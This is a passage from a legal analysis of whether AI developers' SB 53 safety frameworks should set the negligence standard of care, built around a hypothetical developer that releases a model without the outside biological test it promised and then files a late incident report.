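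A real dispute over OpenAI's SB 53 framework raises a similar question. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework says OpenAI will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by failing to publish assessments that the framework required. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied.

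Assigning a tier is about as definite an act as finishing a test. But OpenAI could have assigned tiers privately, so a court would first have to decide whether the framework also promises to publish them. A missing tier is also much less likely to lead to an injury than a missing test.

### Which version governs

Clause A governs Northgate's release. The company breached its duty on March 1, and a revision four days later could not undo the breach, just as a driver who ignored a stop sign on Monday is not excused if the city removes the sign on Friday. The plaintiff had no negligence claim until the injury on March 10, but the date of an injury does not determine which rules applied to earlier conduct.

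The date of publication does not matter here either, because clause A was in force on March 1 whether the revision took effect on March 5 or April 4.

Northgate might reply that the injury came from a use of the model on March 10, when its framework no longer required the test. This argument is stronger if the person who misused the model first got access on March 8, because Northgate could call that sale a separate act. But clause A applies to the release of a model, not to each sale, and the model was on the market only because Northgate had released it untested.

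If Northgate had released the model on March 6 instead, the publication date could decide the case. The company had dropped clause A by then, but its website still showed it. The more natural reading of SB 53's 30-day allowance is that a change takes effect before its publication. On that reading, Northgate would not have violated the statute, and negligence per se would be unavailable. The jury might still hear that Northgate withdrew the promise a day before the release and told nobody for weeks.

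With the original dates, the revision could also make it harder for Northgate to rebut California's presumption of negligence, because it shows how easily the company could have dropped clause A before the release. The plaintiff would also have Northgate's reasons in writing, in its published justification for the change.

### A late incident report

Suppose Northgate learns on March 10 that the misuse is a critical safety incident and that more people are in immediate danger. It misses the 24-hour deadline for telling the authorities. On March 13, a second person is injured in a way that a prompt warning would have prevented. Northgate tells the authorities on March 14.

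This second plaintiff has a much easier case on breach. The legislature chose the deadline, every developer must meet it, and Northgate cannot change it. The jury may have to decide whether the danger was imminent, but it does not have to decide how quickly a careful company would have reported. Skipping the test may have been the more serious lapse, but the late report fits negligence per se better because it broke a rule set by a public body.

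### The law ordered Northgate to keep its word

Little legal scholarship applies negligence per se to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites both acts and quotes California's finding on "due care", but mainly defends ordinary negligence as the basis for AI liability. The arguments about Northgate therefore have to draw on work about related questions.

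The first plaintiff can argue that clause A is the standard of care because the statute required Northgate to follow it. Holding Northgate to the clause is also fair, because the company wrote it and could have removed it before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that developers may choose their rules, but "once you’ve set the rules, you have to follow through with it."

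Using clause A as the standard also has a practical advantage, because the plaintiff would not need an expert to testify that a careful developer would have run the test. Ramakrishnan points out that injured people may struggle to find expert witnesses, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access. Proving causation may still require an expert.

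deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, argued in October that a record filed under a regulation could itself fix the standard of care. The record would cover one exact version of an AI system. It would state the uses the company expects, the highest acceptable failure rate, an expiry date, and a fallback for when monitoring raises an alarm. A company that kept running the system past the expiry date without renewing the record would have violated "a filed duty", and a jury would not have to consider whether it had acted reasonably. deVadoss compares the record to an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which remains effective only while maintenance follows the applicable rules.

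Such a record would be more definite than most framework clauses. But under deVadoss's proposal the company does not control all the important terms, since the regulator sets the tolerated rate of wrongful certification and an independent party chooses the audit cases. No public body set any term of Northgate's test, so the proposal supports clause A only in part.

The criminologist John Braithwaite also made public approval essential in an older proposal, *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). He suggested that governments require each company to write safety rules suited to its business. A regulator would approve the rules or send them back if they were too weak, and outside groups could comment. Each company would have an internal compliance group, whose head would have to tell the regulator whenever management overruled the group. Breaking the approved rules would be punishable by law.

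The framework statutes kept Braithwaite's company-written rules and penalties but left out his requirement that a regulator approve the rules. Under his scheme, clause A would have stayed in force until a regulator agreed to drop it, and the regulator would have learned if managers had overruled the compliance group to skip the test. Braithwaite was writing about public enforcement, not negligence suits, but a court could defer to a rule that a regulator had approved, much as Minnesota's court deferred to the fire code.

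### No public body chose the test

Northgate can argue that if it had dropped clause A on February 28 and released the model the next day, it would not have violated its framework, yet the model would have been just as dangerous and equally untested. Negligence per se would therefore penalise Northgate for failing to amend its framework before the release. No legislature or agency has decided that outside biological tests are worth running, so a jury that considered the test unnecessary would be disagreeing only with Northgate. On this view, the framework should only be evidence.

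SB 53's history offers some support. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics had objected that SB 1047 created new liability for harm caused by AI. Carnegie describes SB 53 as a lighter law with requirements "that companies can fill in as they establish best practices." The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law. The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) likewise advised that SB 53 "does not create new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

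The legislature's findings, which the dataset paper *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, also ask for "standardized" reporting, not standardized precautions.

This history only partly supports Northgate's position. Northgate already owed the public ordinary care, and negligence per se would change only how a plaintiff proves a breach. A legislature can decline to create a new kind of liability without deciding how courts should treat a violation in an ordinary negligence suit. But the history suggests that the legislature was not trying to set the level of care.

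The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, concerns the attack on Hugging Face and alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The alleged failures help support a wider claim that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If clause A were only evidence, a jury could use it in much the same way, though the complaint does not address negligence per se.

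The evidence could be strong. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts in product liability cases already admit a company's internal safety documents to prove what it knew or could foresee. The paper also argues that a prudent AI developer must act on what its own systems reveal. Clause A would help show that Northgate knew about biological misuse and considered an outside test practical. A juror might need little more to conclude that skipping the test was careless.

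In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose a register of AI agents in which companies would record what each agent may do. They argue that a company could then hardly tell the parties it deals with that it had never contemplated conduct outside those limits. But they add that in negligence a defendant's own document "does not fix what a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen." They leave its effect on liability to third parties for later work.

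Northgate could argue that if its framework doesn't determine which dangers a reasonable developer would foresee, it shouldn't determine which precautions such a developer would take. That argument goes further than Blycha and colleagues do. Foreseeability concerns what a developer should have known about a danger, while SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework. Their point may help plaintiffs more, because if Northgate had left biological misuse out of its framework, it could not rely on the omission to show that the danger was unforeseeable.

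*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives a more general reason to prefer ordinary negligence. It argues that common-law rules adapt to new technology better than "bespoke but brittle" ones. Under ordinary negligence, a jury could consider whether the test Northgate promised had become useless. But the brittleness objection is weaker for a safety framework, because the developer can revise it whenever it likes.

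If the framework is treated only as evidence, the plaintiff might need experts to prove that a careful developer would have run the test. The rice cases also show that a judge might not let the jury consider the violation at all.

### A middle course

A court could instead apply negligence per se to definite clauses that were in force when the developer acted and treat the rest of the framework as evidence. It would then use clause A as the standard and let the jury weigh clause B. Courts in New Mexico and New York already separate definite provisions from vague ones, so this would not require a new technique.

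The three approaches would treat Northgate's conduct as follows:

| Approach | Missing test (clause A) | Weak mitigations (clause B) | Late 24-hour report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every published clause is the standard | Breach, unless excused | Breach if the jury finds the mitigations inadequate | Breach, unless excused |
| The framework is evidence only | Jury weighs the violation | Jury weighs the promise | Breach, unless excused |
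| Definite clauses are the standard | Breach, unless excused | Jury weighs the promise | Breach, unless excused |

The first and third rows differ little in practice, because under either approach the jury has to decide how much mitigation was enough. The serious disagreement is therefore about clause A.

The middle course satisfies the specificity requirement but lacks the public adoption present in *Harned* and *Alderman's*. Its supporters have to argue that the statute's order to comply takes the place of adoption, and no court appears to have accepted or rejected that argument. A court would still have to explain why dropping clause A on February 28 should make so much difference.

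The court could reduce that problem by letting a developer rebut the finding of breach with proof that it used a substitute at least as protective as the promised test. Northgate would then escape negligence per se if it had run a better test in-house, but not if it had run no test. Liability would depend more on the loss of protection and less on the order of the paperwork. This would differ from California's present rule, under which the court also considers whether the violator was trying to comply. Judging a substitute would require some of the expert evidence that negligence per se is supposed to avoid, but only in cases where the developer had used one.

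### Rivals would face different standards

Suppose a competitor, Eastway, releases an equally dangerous model on March 1 without an outside test, but its framework never promised one. If clause A sets the standard, the jury must find Northgate in breach unless Northgate has an excuse, while Eastway can argue that it acted reasonably. Yet both companies exposed the public to the same danger. Dickinson values law that applies to everyone in the same way, which this rule would not do. Braithwaite acknowledged a related problem with his own scheme, because rules written for one company might weaken the moral force of laws that should be universal.

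A plaintiff could reply that tort law already treats people differently according to what they undertake to do. A railroad that has always posted a watchman at a crossing may be liable if it withdraws him without warning, even if another railroad has no duty to post one. But that rule mainly protects people who relied on the watchman, and few people injured by an AI model will have read its developer's framework.

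The plaintiff could also point out that the statutes already treat the two companies differently, since California can fine Northgate, but not Eastway, for skipping the test. This rebuts the objection that courts would be creating the inequality, but it does not justify extending that inequality from a penalty of at most $1 million to damages with no such limit.

A better reply is that Eastway still owes ordinary care. Its victims could use Northgate's framework to show that another developer considered the test practical, and a jury might find Eastway negligent too. The two cases would then differ in how a plaintiff proves the breach, which can still decide a close case.

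A legislature could narrow the gap further. One option Ramakrishnan raises is extra liability for a developer that tortiously causes a catastrophe after failing to use a concrete precaution that a comparable developer uses. The omission would have to be a plausible cause of the harm. Eastway could then face extra liability if a comparable developer was running outside biological tests, whatever Eastway's own framework promised. A drawback is that each developer would have a reason to hope that its rivals did not adopt expensive precautions. Because the option depends on what rivals do, a promise that Northgate had never kept would not count against Eastway.

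Braithwaite's scheme deals with the problem earlier, because the regulator could refuse to approve Eastway's rules until they included a comparable test. Companies could still have different rules, but none could choose a standard below the regulator's minimum.

### The careful drafter would carry the most liability

The objection about rivals also applies to what developers write. If Northgate's lawyers expect clause A to bind a jury, they may replace it with clause B. The same concern arose with the police manuals, but here everyone could also end up knowing less about the risks. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that society relies on them to discover. An outside biological test is one way to discover such risks, and making such commitments binding could make developers reluctant to commit to one.

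The simplest reply is that a promise exposes a developer to liability only if the developer breaks it. If Northgate had finished the test, clause A would not have hurt it in court, and the results might have helped it show that it took care. This reply works well for precautions that a company fully controls. It is less reassuring for a promise covering dozens of future models, because even a conscientious company will occasionally fail to keep it for one of them.

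deVadoss's simulations suggest that a company's own declarations need an outside check. In 500 simulated cases, a company declared which uses its AI system would face, and an audit tested the system on that mix. A company could therefore improve its chances by declaring mostly easy uses. With no penalty for doing so, companies declared the true mix in only 2.4% of cases. Among the 421 systems whose true failure rate was above the limit, the chance of wrongful certification rose from 0.2% to about 46%. A strong enough penalty, based on how customers actually used the system, brought it back to about 0.2%.

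No real company took part, and declaring a mix of uses differs from promising a test, but the incentive is similar. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its promises but not for promising too few precautions, provided that the framework covers the required topics. Negligence per se would add liability for breaking a promise without adding any for making a weak one.

Treating clause A only as evidence would reduce this incentive but not remove it, since a jury can still find a broken promise persuasive. Ramakrishnan's other suggestions address it more directly. A legislature could impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone after failing to employ competent, independent evaluators to investigate that kind of risk. Northgate could not avoid those damages by deleting clause A, because they would depend on whether it had employed such evaluators, not on its framework.

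Until a legislature does something similar, a developer can limit its exposure while keeping its commitments specific by allowing substitutes approved in writing, as the Safeguards Rule does. If clause A had included that exception, Northgate could have approved a substitute when a contractor was late or a test was outdated. Northgate would still have broken the clause if nobody had run a test or approved a substitute by March 1.
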